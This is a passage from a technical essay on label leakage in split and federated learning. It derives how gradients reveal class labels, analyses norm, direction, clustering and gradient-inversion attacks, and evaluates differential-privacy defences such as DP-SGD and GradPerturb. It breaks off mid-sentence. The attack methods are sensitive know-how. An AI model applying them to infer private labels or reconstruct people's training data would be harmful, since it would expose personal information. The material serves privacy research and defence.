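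That drop is almost entirely an effect of the scale. Liu and colleagues adjust their figures so that random guessing on a ten-class dataset always scores 10%, however many classes the new task has. A perfect attack on odd and even digits would score 20%, so a score of 18.7% means the attacker got 93% of the labels right. Their results for photographs of house numbers are more convincing. The score of an attack that clusters the activations fell from 20.5%, about twice the rate of guessing, to 11.5% or less on the new tasks. The full model was still right about 90% of the time. Here, the attack worked only to the extent that the labels matched visible differences between the pictures.

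### Whether a correct prediction is a privacy harm

Even if the features explain Sun and colleagues' result, the platform gained a way to rank users by how likely they are to click. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a loss of privacy.

Several of the people who developed differential privacy say that statistical inference about a person does not violate that person's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) responds to a study of the United States Census Bureau's plan to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. The study's researchers had predicted the ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Predictions based on the protected data were as accurate as those based on older census data, and the researchers took this as a sign that the protection might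 be inadequate.

Bun and colleagues answer with the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The research was finished before he was born and did not use his data, so it cannot have violated his privacy. They write that to say it did is to "define science to be a privacy attack". They add that a prediction of ethnicity from a name and address changes when the person moves house, which shows that it describes a pattern in the population rather than a fact taken from that person's census form.

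This is why differential privacy compares a release that uses a person's true data with one that doesn't, rather than comparing what people believe before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that a before-and-after comparison treats everything anyone learns as a violation, including the link between smoking and cancer. Forbidding such learning would also defeat the purpose of training a model. Mr. S could not have protected himself by keeping his record out of the research, and differential privacy guarantees only the protection he would have had by keeping it out.

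Supporters of this view still accept that high accuracy can be evidence of a privacy failure. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues give the example of an attacker who correctly guesses whether each person in a database has sickle cell disease 99.999% of the time. If an attack can do this on arbitrary datasets, they argue, the method meant to protect the data has failed. Arbitrary datasets include those whose features don't help predict the disease. On a dataset with evenly split, unpredictable labels, an epsilon of 0.1 limits accuracy to 52.5%, so an attack this accurate would prove the guarantee false.

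Critics reply that the people whose labels an attacker infers may not care how the attacker did it. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, a 2021 workshop paper that pointed out the problem before Wu and colleagues did, concludes that the guarantees of label DP are much weaker than they look, because an attacker can use the features to remove the noise from the labels. It finds that the guarantees are strong exactly when no good classifier exists. Wu and colleagues accept that attackers can recover the labels, but regard this as a privacy violation only if the attack has an advantage.

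Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that inference from population patterns is harmless only if the attacker already knows the patterns. They tested this by trying to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. Ethnicity was an input to the model, not the label, but the same question arises. An attacker with 5,000 other records but no access to the model chose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic and was right about 62% of them. Access to the model's internal workings raised this only to 64%. With just 50 other records, the attacker was right about 24% without the model and 50% with it, having learned from the model population patterns that the records alone did not reveal. Training with differential privacy did not remove this risk, which was the same for patients whose records were not in the training data.

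These results do not contradict Bun and colleagues, because the two groups make different comparisons. Epsilon limits the effect of including Ana's true label in the training data. Jayaraman and Evans measure the effect of releasing the model at all, which Ana cannot prevent by withholding her record. If the company that owns the labels does not want the platform to predict who will buy, it has to restrict access to the model, including the lower layers that the platform normally keeps in split learning. Reducing epsilon would prevent these predictions only if it added so much noise that the model could no longer predict purchases for the company either.

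## How gradients reveal the class and how much noise hides it

An attacker may have the gradients from training as well as the features, and these gradients depend directly on each person's label. For the loss functions that most classifiers use, a short calculation gives the exact form of this dependence. It also gives the amount of noise needed to hide a label from a well-informed attacker, which does not depend on the number of model parameters.

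### The sign of a binary gradient

A binary classifier computes a score s from the features and converts it into a probability r = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the label is positive. The logarithmic loss is −log r for a positive label and −log(1 − r) for a negative one. The derivatives of these two expressions with respect to s are r − 1 and r. If y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, both derivatives equal r − y. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to anything that feeds into the score, such as the parameters or the activations of a lower layer, is

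$$g=(r-y)\,v,$$

where v is the gradient of the score itself and, as noted earlier, does not depend on the label. Because r lies strictly between 0 and 1, the label sets the sign: g points along v for a negative label and against it for a positive one. An attacker who knows the model and Ana's features can compute v and read her label from a single exact gradient.

The two candidate gradients differ by exactly v, whatever the model predicts, so a gradient can still reveal a label late in training, when the model has already learned most of the labels. Suppose that v has length 10, Ana's label is positive and the model gives that label a probability of 99%. Her gradient then has a length of only 0.1. A negative label would have produced a gradient of length 9.9, so a gradient close to zero is strong evidence that her label is positive.

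### One negative entry among several classes

With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$r_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The loss for a record with label y is −log r_y, which equals −s_y + log Σ_j e^{s_j}. The derivative of the second term with respect to s_k is r_k, and the first term contributes −1 for the true class only. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore r − e_y, where e_y is a vector with 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. If the last layer computes the scores from features h by multiplying them by a weight matrix, the gradient for those weights is

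$$(r-e_y)\,h^{\top}.$$

This matrix has one row per class, and each row is a multiple of h. Suppose a model sorts biopsies into three classes and gives Ana probabilities of 0.6 for negative, 0.3 for borderline and 0.1 for positive. Then r − e_y is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) if her label is negative, (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) if it is borderline and (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) if it is positive.

| Ana's label | Entry for "negative" | Entry for "borderline" | Entry for "positive" |
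|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Borderline | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Only the true label's entry is negative, because it is the only one with 1 subtracted from it. If h is (1, 2) and Ana's label is positive, the rows of the weight gradient are (0.6, 1.2), (0.3, 0.6) and (−0.9, −1.8), and the one negative row reveals the label. As in the binary case, the difference between the gradients for two candidate labels does not depend on the prediction. For "negative" and "positive", it is always (−1, 0, 1) times h, which here has length √2 × √5, or about 3.16.

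*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes this rule, which the iDLG attack introduced in 2020. If the last layer has bias terms, their gradient is r − e_y. Without them, the attacker can use the gradient of the weights. In many networks, activations are never negative, so each row of this gradient has the same sign as its entry in r − e_y. Even if some activations are negative, the row for the true label points in the opposite direction to all the others.

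In *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Liang and He (2024) tested the rule on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using one image per gradient. It recovered between 95.6% and 100% of the labels.

Some common training techniques break the rule without protecting the label. Label smoothing, for example, might replace a target of 1 for the true class with 0.9 and share the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. If the model predicts the true class with a probability of 0.95, the entry for that class is +0.05, so it is no longer negative. Wang and colleagues recover the label anyway by using the fact that every row is a multiple of h. They guess the multiplier, compute the features it implies, run them through the known last layer to get r, and subtract the gradient entries to get a candidate label. They then search for the multiplier that makes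 all the entries except the largest as equal as possible, because smoothing produces labels of that form. This recovered at least 99% of the smoothed labels in their main test.

Language models have the same structure, with the next token (a word or word fragment) as the label. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) prove that the last-layer gradient for a token combines two sums. One is over the contexts that the token actually followed, and the other is a background term over all contexts, weighted by the probability that the model gave the token. Their attack uses the first sum to work out which token came next.

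The sign rule needs the gradient of a single example. In a batch, the rows for different examples add up, so a class can have a positive total even when some of the examples carry its label. Attackers can still estimate how many examples belong to each class, but those counts do not reveal which example has which label. Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks in federated learning and found that most became ineffective when clients averaged gradients over batches and took several local steps before sending an update. Those tests measured image reconstruction, which requires much more information than recovering a label.

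### Guessing from length and direction

In split learning, batching does not provide this protection, because the platform receives a separate gradient for each user. But the platform does not know the company's upper layers, so it cannot compute v. Li and colleagues found two ways to recover binary labels without v.

The norm attack ranks users by the length of their gradients, which is |r − y| times the length of v. The length of v has a similar distribution for both classes, since v does not depend on the label. But |r − y| is the model's error, which tends to be larger for positive examples. A person with no interest in a product will almost certainly not buy it, while someone who is interested may or may not. The model can therefore be confident about many negatives but few positives.

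For a model with well-calibrated probabilities, the size of the difference follows from the share π of users who are positive. Among users with a prediction of r, a fraction r are positive, each with an error of 1 − r, and a fraction 1 − r are negative, each with an error of r. The two groups therefore have the same total error, r(1 − r), at every value of r. But there are fewer positives, so their average error is larger by a factor of (1 − π)/π. If 10% of users are positive, that factor is 9, and if 3% are, it is about 32.

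The attack can also work on balanced data. In an example by Li and colleagues, half the records are positive. The positives share one range of feature values with a tenth of the negatives, and the other negatives fall in a separate range. The best possible model predicts "positive" with probability 10/11 in the shared range and 0 elsewhere. The average error is 1/11 for both classes, but every positive has an error of 1/11, while nine in ten negatives have an error of zero and the rest have an error of 10/11. If v has the same length for every record, a random positive has a longer gradient than a random negative 90% of the time, so the attack has a leak AUC of 0.9.

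The direction attack uses the sign of r − y. For two users a and b, the cosine of the angle between their gradients is

$$\cos(g_a,g_b)=\operatorname{sign}(r_a-y_a)\,\operatorname{sign}(r_b-y_b)\,\cos(v_a,v_b).$$

The product of the two signs is +1 if the users have the same label and −1 if they have different labels. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the angle between v_a and v_b was always acute, so the last factor was positive. Two gradients therefore form an acute angle if their labels match and an obtuse angle if they differ. Li and colleagues attribute the acute angles between the v vectors to activation functions whose slope is never negative. That explanation is incomplete, because the weights in the upper layers can be negative. Another probable reason is that every user's gradient passes back through the same weights, which makes the v vectors similar. If the upper part of the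 model is a single linear layer, v is identical for every user.

For this attack, the platform only needs to know which label is rarer. In a batch of 100 users with 10 buyers, a buyer's gradient forms an acute angle with those of the 9 other buyers, while a non-buyer's does so with those of the 89 other non-buyers. The platform labels a user as a buyer if their gradient forms an acute angle with fewer than half of the others. To measure the leakage, Li and colleagues used a stronger version, in which the attacker has the exact gradient of one positive example and ranks the other examples by the cosine between their gradients and that one.

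On Criteo's advertising data, the norm attack's leak AUC stayed above 0.9 during the first 500 steps of training, and the direction attack's was 1. Both attacks work only with two classes. With more classes, the outcome depends on what the company computes. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *LEA* that if the company only adds up the other parties' outputs and applies a softmax, each returned gradient is r − e_y. An attacker can then read the label from the negative entry with up to 100% accuracy.

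None of these messages contained noise, so the attacks say nothing against differential privacy.

### Only one direction of the noise matters

Now suppose the developer uses DP-SGD. As in the earlier example of a single noisy step, an attacker who knows every other record in the batch is left with Ana's clipped gradient plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate. The attacker also knows the model and Ana's features, so they can compute both candidate gradients. Let Δ be the distance between the two gradients after clipping.

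When both labels are equally likely, the best guess is again the candidate closer to the observed point. To see which part of the noise affects this guess, split the noise into a component along the line through the two candidates and a remainder at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the remainder adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cannot change which candidate is closer. The attacker guesses wrong only if the component along the line carries the point more than halfway towards the other candidate. That component has a standard deviation of σC, whatever the direction of the line and however many coordinates the gradient has. Therefore

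$$\text{accuracy at even odds}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma C}\right)\le\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the worst case, the two candidate gradients have length C and point in opposite directions. This happens with binary labels whenever clipping shortens both candidates. With three or more classes, the candidates are usually not exactly opposite, so the attack is slightly weaker. In the three-class example, suppose training changes only the last layer and C is 1. Clipping then shortens the gradients for "negative" and "positive" from lengths of 1.14 and 2.51 to 1, which leaves them 1.68 apart. The table compares an attack on these two labels with the worst case.

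| Noise multiplier σ | Accuracy in the three-class example | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% |

Clipping can make the distance between the candidate gradients depend on the prediction, which the unclipped distance does not. The attack's accuracy also depends on C. If C were 10, neither gradient would need clipping and the distance would stay at 3.16, but the noise would be ten times larger. At σ = 1, the attack would then be right only 56% of the time. The limit Φ(1/σ) would still be 84%, because it must also hold for records with much longer gradients.

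The number of parameters does not appear in the formula because the attacker only has to decide which of two known gradients the noise was added to, and almost all the noise lies in directions that don't affect that decision. In a model with a million parameters, a noise multiplier of 0.5 produces a noise vector about 500C long, while no clipped gradient is longer than C. The attacker can still identify the label up to 98% of the time.

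For the same reason, better denoising software cannot improve the attack. When a label has two known candidates, picking the closer one is already the best possible method. A good model of what pictures look like does help an attacker reconstruct training pictures, because a picture has countless possible values. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to reconstruct them from gradients with Gaussian noise, and gets better pictures than earlier attacks.

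### What the formula assumes

This calculation assumes an extremely well-informed attacker, who knows the parameters, Ana's features, all the other gradients in the batch, and that her record was used. Hayes and colleagues make similar assumptions for their attack on whole records, which computes how probable the noisy gradients would be for each candidate record on a list. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) uses the same attack to test bounds on image reconstruction.

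In split learning, the platform cannot compute the candidates, so it has to estimate the direction of v from the gradients it receives. Noise in other directions makes this harder, so having many dimensions can hinder a poorly informed attacker. This does not strengthen the differential privacy guarantee, which has to hold even against an attacker who can compute the candidates.

The formula also assumes that both labels are equally likely beforehand. If only 3% of users are positive, guessing "negative" for everyone is right 97% of the time, and at σ = 1 the best attack raises this to just 97.4%. But the attack can still rank users well. When the noise has a standard deviation of τ along the line between the candidates, the leak AUC is

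$$\text{leak AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right).$$

For a single step with σ = 1 and candidates 2C apart, this is 0.92, however rare the positive label is.

### Repeated views, batches and secret sampling

Training takes many steps, and each one may give the attacker another view of the same label. If Ana's record takes part in T steps with fresh noise each time, the attacker can add up the evidence. In the worst case, the signal grows in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T, so

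$$\text{accuracy at even odds}\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}\right).$$

With σ = 4, the limit rises from 60% after one view to 84% after 16 and 98% after 64. The developer would need a noise multiplier of 400 to hold it at 60% over 10,000 views. Hayes and colleagues' bound for runs that use every record at every step likewise depends on the number of steps T and the noise multiplier σ only through T/σ². The evidence accumulates only if the noise is fresh each time, because sending the same noisy gradient twice reveals nothing new.

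An outsider who sees only the finished model does not see the individual noisy gradients. When Hayes and colleagues reconstructed images from models trained with large epsilons, an attack that used all the noisy gradients did orders of magnitude better than one that used only the final parameters.

Batching makes the attack harder if the attacker doesn't know the other records. Suppose Ana shares a batch with 599 people whose clipped gradients all have length C and lie along the same line as hers, and whose labels are as unpredictable as coin flips. The sum of their gradients then has a standard deviation of about 24C, far more than the added noise at σ = 1, and the attack's maximum accuracy falls from 84% to 52%. This protection disappears if the attacker learns the other labels. It also weakens if the gradients point in sufficiently different directions, because an attacker who knows everyone's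 features can then estimate all the labels together by least squares. The differential privacy guarantee therefore doesn't include this protection. Dividing the sum by the batch size adds no protection, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

The guarantee does account for random sampling, but it requires that the attacker not know whether the target's record was in a particular batch. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* withholds this fact from its otherwise well-informed attacker. In the earlier run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and a sampling rate of 1%, Ana's record is used in about 100 steps. If the attacker knew which ones, the limit on their accuracy would be Φ(√100/4), or 99.4%. Without that knowledge, the limit is about 60%, according to the approximation by Cherubin and colleagues.

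Split learning has neither advantage. The platform chooses the users in each batch, so it knows when Ana takes part, and it receives her gradient separately. If the company adds noise to each message, the limit is Φ(√T/σ), where T is the number of times the company sends Ana's gradient. A developer who copied a noise multiplier from a DP-SGD run with secret sampling would badly overestimate the protection.

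### Why heavy noise failed on skin images

Li and colleagues added noise to the gradients in split learning and measured how much the attacks suffered. One of their datasets came from ISIC, a collection of skin images for detecting melanoma. They kept all 584 positive images and nine times as many negative ones. Each gradient had 1,600 coordinates. In their simplest defence, the company adds isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same standard deviation in every direction. They set that standard deviation to

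$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{t}{1600}}\;\lVert g_{\max}\rVert,$$

where g_max is the longest gradient in the batch and t is an adjustable setting. Even with t above 20, the direction attack still had a leak AUC above 0.9.

At t = 20, the noise vector is typically √20, or about 4.5, times as long as the longest gradient. But the noise spreads evenly over 1,600 dimensions, so its standard deviation along the line that separates the classes is only √(20/1600), or about 0.11, times the longest gradient's length. According to the AUC formula, the leak AUC reaches 0.9 when a positive and a negative gradient are only about a fifth of that length apart.

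The noise had more effect on the norm attack, because a vector's length depends on all its coordinates. For a positive gradient of length g_max and a negative one close to zero, noise at t = 20 would reduce the norm attack's leak AUC to about 0.84, while an attack using the right direction would still be almost perfect. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that isotropic noise works reasonably well against the norm attack but much worse against the direction attack.

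Each reported leak AUC is the 95th percentile across training batches, so a typical batch probably leaked less. The direction attack also used the exact gradient of one positive example, which a real platform would have to approximate.

If the company put all of its noise along the line between the classes, the same total length of noise would reduce the leak AUC to 0.56 for two gradients that are one g_max apart. Defences that use different noise for each class use this effect. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes GradPerturb, a method with a differential privacy guarantee that also puts its noise along the line between the gradients for the true label and an alternative label.

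### Noise with and without an epsilon

Li and colleagues' isotropic noise had no epsilon, because they did not clip the gradients and the amount of noise depended on the longest gradient in the batch, which depended on the labels. Their result therefore does not show that a differential privacy guarantee failed. Even a valid guarantee with this little noise would have been nearly worthless. If they had clipped every gradient to a fixed length C and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.11C, a single message would have had an epsilon of about 235 for a change of label, at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Training sent a new message about each image on each of 1,000 passes over the data.

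Adding noise gives an epsilon guarantee only if clipping or something similar limits each record's influence, the developer sets the noise in proportion to that limit without looking at the private data, and an accountant adds up the privacy loss over every message the attacker sees. Without the limit, the same noise can be overwhelming for one record and negligible for another. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker guessing the label is right only 52% of the time when the candidate gradients are 0.01 apart, but almost always right when they are 10 apart.

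Some recent experiments with "noisy gradients" use calibrated noise, and others do not. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used calibrated noise. They trained models with DP-SGD at epsilons of 8, 25 and 50, using the Opacus library, and tried to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from intercepted gradients. The reconstruction they show for an epsilon of 8 is unrecognisable, which is good evidence that the noise hides the images but not that it hides the labels.

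Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested PDP-SGD, which its developers present as differentially private. It gave no discernible protection, and the reconstructed digit was practically identical to the one from unprotected training. In the form they tested, PDP-SGD adds a penalty to the loss function but no random noise to the gradient. A well-informed attacker can therefore perfectly distinguish two labels that lead to different gradients, so no finite epsilon can hold for the intercepted message. The researchers see the result as a disconnect between a formal guarantee and its practical effect, but the missing noise is a simpler explanation. Their table of results lists no epsilon for PDP-SGD, so its failure is not a counterexample to differential privacy.

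Jiang and colleagues added Laplace noise to the gradients in vertical federated learning, where the parties hold different features of the same people. They describe neither clipping nor accounting, so this noise has no epsilon. At a noise level of 0.1, the joint model became much less accurate while their attack remained accurate. More noise defeated the attack.

Much of this resilience comes from how the attack works. The attacker first sorts people into clusters using their own features, then tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters. For each assignment, they train a model for one round and compare its gradient with the real one. On breast cancer data with two classes, there are only two possible assignments. In split learning with a neural network, the correct one had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the real gradient, and the wrong one had −0.70. Noise stops the attack only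 if it reverses that order. The attacker therefore needs only a single bit from the gradient about the whole group of 569 patients, and gets the rest from the clusters. A small epsilon for each patient's label might not prevent this, because hundreds of patients contribute to the same bit.

Shrikanth and colleagues studied an attacker who takes part in federated training and tries to recover other participants' sentences from the combined gradient. The attack exactly recovered 100 of the 128 film-review sentences in a batch. When they added Gaussian noise without an epsilon to the shared gradient, it recovered none, even at the lowest noise level they tested. With clipping but no noise, all 100 sentences were still recoverable.

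This success against a strong attack does not establish how much privacy the noise provides. Exact recovery requires every token in a sentence to be right, and the attack accepts a sentence only if its predicted gradients match the observed ones within set tolerances. A little noise may break that check while leaving plenty of evidence about individual tokens. A new attack that tolerated noise could then succeed at the same noise level, whereas a valid epsilon would have limited that attack in advance.

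## Messages that a guarantee on the model does not cover

The epsilon of DP-SGD covers a noisy sum of clipped gradients and the weights computed from it. In split learning, the company also sends the platform a separate gradient for each user, which this epsilon does not cover. A company that trains its own layers with DP-SGD can therefore calculate a small epsilon for them and still reveal every label.

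### One exchange, message by message

Suppose the company's part of the network is a single linear layer with weights w = (1, −2). The platform puts Ana in a batch, runs its layers on her features and sends the activations a = (2, 1). The company computes a score of 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which gives a purchase probability r of 0.5. Ana did buy, so y is 1 and the error r − y is −0.5. The company calculates two gradients from this error.

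The gradient for the company's weights is (r − y)a = (−1, −0.5). DP-SGD clips it, adds it to the other users' gradients, adds noise to the sum and updates w. The gradient for Ana's activations is (r − y)w = (−0.5, 1). It would have been (0.5, −1) if she had bought nothing. The company sends this gradient to the platform, which needs it to improve the lower layers. DP-SGD neither clips it nor adds noise to it, because it is not a gradient for the company's weights.

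Noise in the weights doesn't hide the label either. Suppose heavy noise has moved w to (−7, 4). Each buyer's message is then a negative multiple of (−7, 4), and everyone else's is a positive multiple. The direction attack therefore still works, however small the epsilon is.

| Step | What it produces | Does the upper layers' epsilon cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform picks a batch | A list of users | No need, since the list contains no labels |
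| The platform runs its layers | Activations for each user | No, once earlier gradients have changed the lower layers |
| The company updates its layers | A noisy sum of clipped gradients | Yes in the first step, but not reliably afterwards |
| The company replies | One exact gradient per user | No |
| The platform updates its layers | New lower-layer weights | No |

The epsilon becomes unreliable even for the company's own weights because the standard proof assumes that changing Ana's label changes only her term in the sum, by at most 2C. In split learning, her exact gradient also changes the platform's layers, which produce the activations for everyone in the next batch, so all their gradients can change too. In a batch of 600, the sum could in theory change by 1,200C, but a standard privacy accountant would still calculate epsilon for a change of 2C.

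### Labels recovered despite DP-SGD

In *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, Liu and Lyu (2022) attacked a label holder who trained the upper layers with DP-SGD. A journal version appeared later as *Similarity-Based Label Inference Attack Against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024).

In this attack, the party without labels collects the returned gradients, scales each to length 1 and sorts them into as many clusters as there are classes. It needs one labelled example per class to initialize the clusters and identify which class each represents. Gradients from examples with the same label tend to point in similar directions, because the factor r − e_y has its negative entry in the same position.

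Without any defence, the attack recovered every training label in six image datasets when the attacker, the party without labels, held all but the last layer. These included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, even though the model classified only half of its test images correctly. When the attacker held only the first layer, the attack's accuracy stayed above 96% on four datasets but fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100.

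For the test with DP-SGD, Liu and Lyu used four of the datasets and gave the label holder the last two or three layers. They trained these layers with the Opacus library, at epsilons from 0.1 to 58.6 and a delta of one divided by the dataset's size. They reported the accuracies only in plots. In most cases, the attack identified more labels correctly than the model did. The attack became inaccurate only where the model did too, for example at epsilons below 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

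Liu and Lyu's experiment supports the conclusion that DP-SGD on the upper layers does not protect the gradients those layers send back. This is narrower than their own conclusion that differential privacy "cannot protect the private labels". The attack used messages that the DP algorithm did not produce, so its success doesn't contradict the epsilon guarantee.

The attack's failure at small epsilons also does not show that the labels were safe. The attack combines gradients from many batches, which Liu and Lyu justify by assuming that the upper weights hardly change from one batch to the next. Heavy noise breaks that assumption by moving the weights at every step, so gradients of the same class point in different directions in different batches. An attacker who clustered each batch separately would probably have done better.

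The platform's own layers can also store labels. In runs without differential privacy, Liu and Lyu clustered the activations after training, for both training images and new ones. The clusters gave the right label for 99.7% of training images and 72.3% of new ones on CIFAR-10, and for 81.4% and 26.0% on CIFAR-100. An attack that relied only on what the images show should do about as well on new images as on training images, as this one did on handwritten digits (89.1% and 88.9%). The lower layers in the CIFAR runs had evidently memorised many of the training labels, and in split learning the party without labels keeps those layers.

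### Whether differential privacy can apply

Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not apply to split learning, for two reasons. The platform chooses the users in each batch, so it already knows who took part. The company also can't average or shuffle the gradients before sending them, because the platform has to combine each gradient with the same user's activations.

Their description of split learning is correct, and split learning does rule out the secret sampling and shared noise that make DP-SGD efficient. An add-or-remove guarantee would also be odd, since it would hide Ana's presence in the data from a platform that put her there. But the definition of differential privacy requires only an output and a set of neighbouring datasets, and the output need not combine several people's data. A survey in which each person randomly changes their own answer before giving it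 can satisfy the definition, even if the researchers publish every answer separately.

In *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (2022), Yang, Yao and colleagues apply the definition with the transcript as the output and neighbouring datasets that differ in one label. They call the resulting guarantee transcript DP. Under this definition, Ana's participation is public and only her label is secret.

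Transcript DP is stronger than label DP for the finished model. As Yang and colleagues point out, any protocol that satisfies transcript DP yields a central training algorithm that satisfies label DP with the same epsilon and delta. They leave open whether a general conversion exists in the other direction. That conversion is easy for algorithms that randomise the labels once and then train normally, because the company can randomise its labels in the same way and use them in ordinary split learning. This doesn't work for DP-SGD, which adds noise only after summing the gradients.

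### One noisy label for each user

GradPerturb, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, adds noise only along the line between the gradients for the two possible labels. For each user, the company takes three steps:

1. It calculates g₀ and g₁, the gradients that the user's record would have with a negative and a positive label.
2. It draws a random number u from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero, with scale 1/ε.
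3. It sends g_y + u(g_{1−y} − g_y), where y is the true label.

If the true label is negative, the message equals (1 − u)g₀ + ug₁. If it is positive, the message equals ug₀ + (1 − u)g₁. Both have the form

$$(1-\tilde y)\,g_0+\tilde y\,g_1,$$

where ỹ is u for a negative label and 1 − u for a positive one. Because u and −u have the same distribution, ỹ is in both cases the true label plus Laplace noise.

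With the logarithmic loss, the result is even simpler. If v is again the gradient of the score, g₀ is rv and g₁ is (r − 1)v, so the message is

$$(r-\tilde y)\,v .$$

This is the ordinary gradient with ỹ in place of y, so adding noise to the gradient with GradPerturb is the same as training on a noisy label. Suppose r is 0.3, Ana's label is 1 and the noise is −0.6. Her noisy label is then 0.4, and the company sends −0.1v instead of −0.7v. Noisy labels can fall outside 0 to 1. The noise averages zero, so the gradient is right on average.

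The two true labels are 1 apart, and shifting a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε by 1 changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The noisy label therefore has an epsilon of ε and a delta of zero, and so does the message, because it is post-processing of the noisy label. The company doesn't need to clip anything, because the labels are never more than 1 apart, however long the gradients are.

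The company also has to protect the updates to its own layers, because those layers shape every later message. If it added separate noise to the message and to these updates, it would in effect release two noisy copies of each label, and Yang and colleagues' proof would give a total epsilon of 2ε. They instead add noise once, at the last hidden layer, and compute both the message and the company's update from the result, which keeps the total at ε.

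This proof assumes that training uses each record once. For repeated passes, the company stores each user's random number and reuses it whenever that user's record comes up again. The entire transcript then depends only on the features, the noisy labels and random choices unrelated to the labels, so epsilon stays the same over any number of passes.

If the company added fresh noise to the labels on each pass, the platform could average the noise away. At an epsilon of 1, the platform could guess a binary label correctly 69.7% of the time from one noisy copy, if both labels are equally likely. After 100 passes, averaging the noisy copies would give the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and basic composition would put epsilon at 100. Even when the company reuses stored noise, the guarantee holds only if it never uses the true labels for anything else the platform can observe, such as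 deciding when to stop training.

### Results on advertising data

Yang and colleagues tested GradPerturb on click prediction with data from Criteo and Avazu, another advertising company. They tried Laplace noise and also randomised response, which the table lists as flipped labels.

They used the norm attack and two others. The spectral attack scores gradients the way the attack by Sun and colleagues scores activations. The shortest-distance attack uses knowledge of the company's layers and picks whichever of g₀ and g₁ is closer to the message. On Avazu without noise, all three attacks had an AUC of at least 0.989, and the model's AUC on new users was 0.752.

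| Data | Protection | Epsilon | Model's test AUC | Norm attack AUC | Spectral attack AUC | Shortest-distance attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | Laplace noise | 0.1 | 0.669 | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.524 |
| Avazu | Laplace noise | 1 | 0.742 | 0.578 | 0.574 | 0.696 |
| Avazu | Laplace noise | 10 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.962 |
| Avazu | Flipped labels | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
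| Avazu | Flipped labels | 1 | 0.734 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.779 |
| Avazu | Flipped labels | 10 | 0.752 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Criteo | Laplace noise | 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.524 |
| Criteo | Laplace noise | 1 | 0.764 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.696 |
| Criteo | Laplace noise | 10 | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.997 |
| Criteo | Flipped labels | 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| Criteo | Flipped labels | 1 | 0.750 | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.731 |
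| Criteo | Flipped labels | 10 | 0.779 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 1.000 |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the attacks do little better than guessing, but the model loses much of its accuracy. Raising epsilon to 10 makes the model about as good as it is without protection, but leaves the labels almost fully exposed. An epsilon of 1 with Laplace noise is a reasonable compromise, and lowers the model's AUC on Avazu by about 0.01.

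Laplace noise gave more accurate models than flipping labels did at epsilons of 0.1 and 1, especially at 0.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because flipping biases the gradients, while Laplace noise leaves them correct on average. They also tried Gaussian noise spread evenly over all directions, for which they report no epsilon. When the shortest-distance attack succeeded equally often, this noise reduced the model's accuracy about as much as Laplace noise along the single line. That would be expected if noise in the other directions neither hinders the attack nor harms training much.

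The choice of attack matters most at an epsilon of 1. With Laplace noise on Avazu, the shortest-distance attack reaches an AUC of 0.696, while the norm and spectral attacks stay below 0.58. Someone who tried only those two might think the labels nearly safe, and Yang and colleagues call the lower figures "a false sense of security". With flipped labels on Criteo, the norm attack did as well as the shortest-distance attack, so even a platform that does not know the company's layers can sometimes reach the limit.

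### An AUC above the limit

One result in the table looks impossible. With flipped labels at an epsilon of 1, the shortest-distance attack on Avazu had an AUC of 0.779. For a single user's label, the highest AUC that a pure epsilon guarantee allows is

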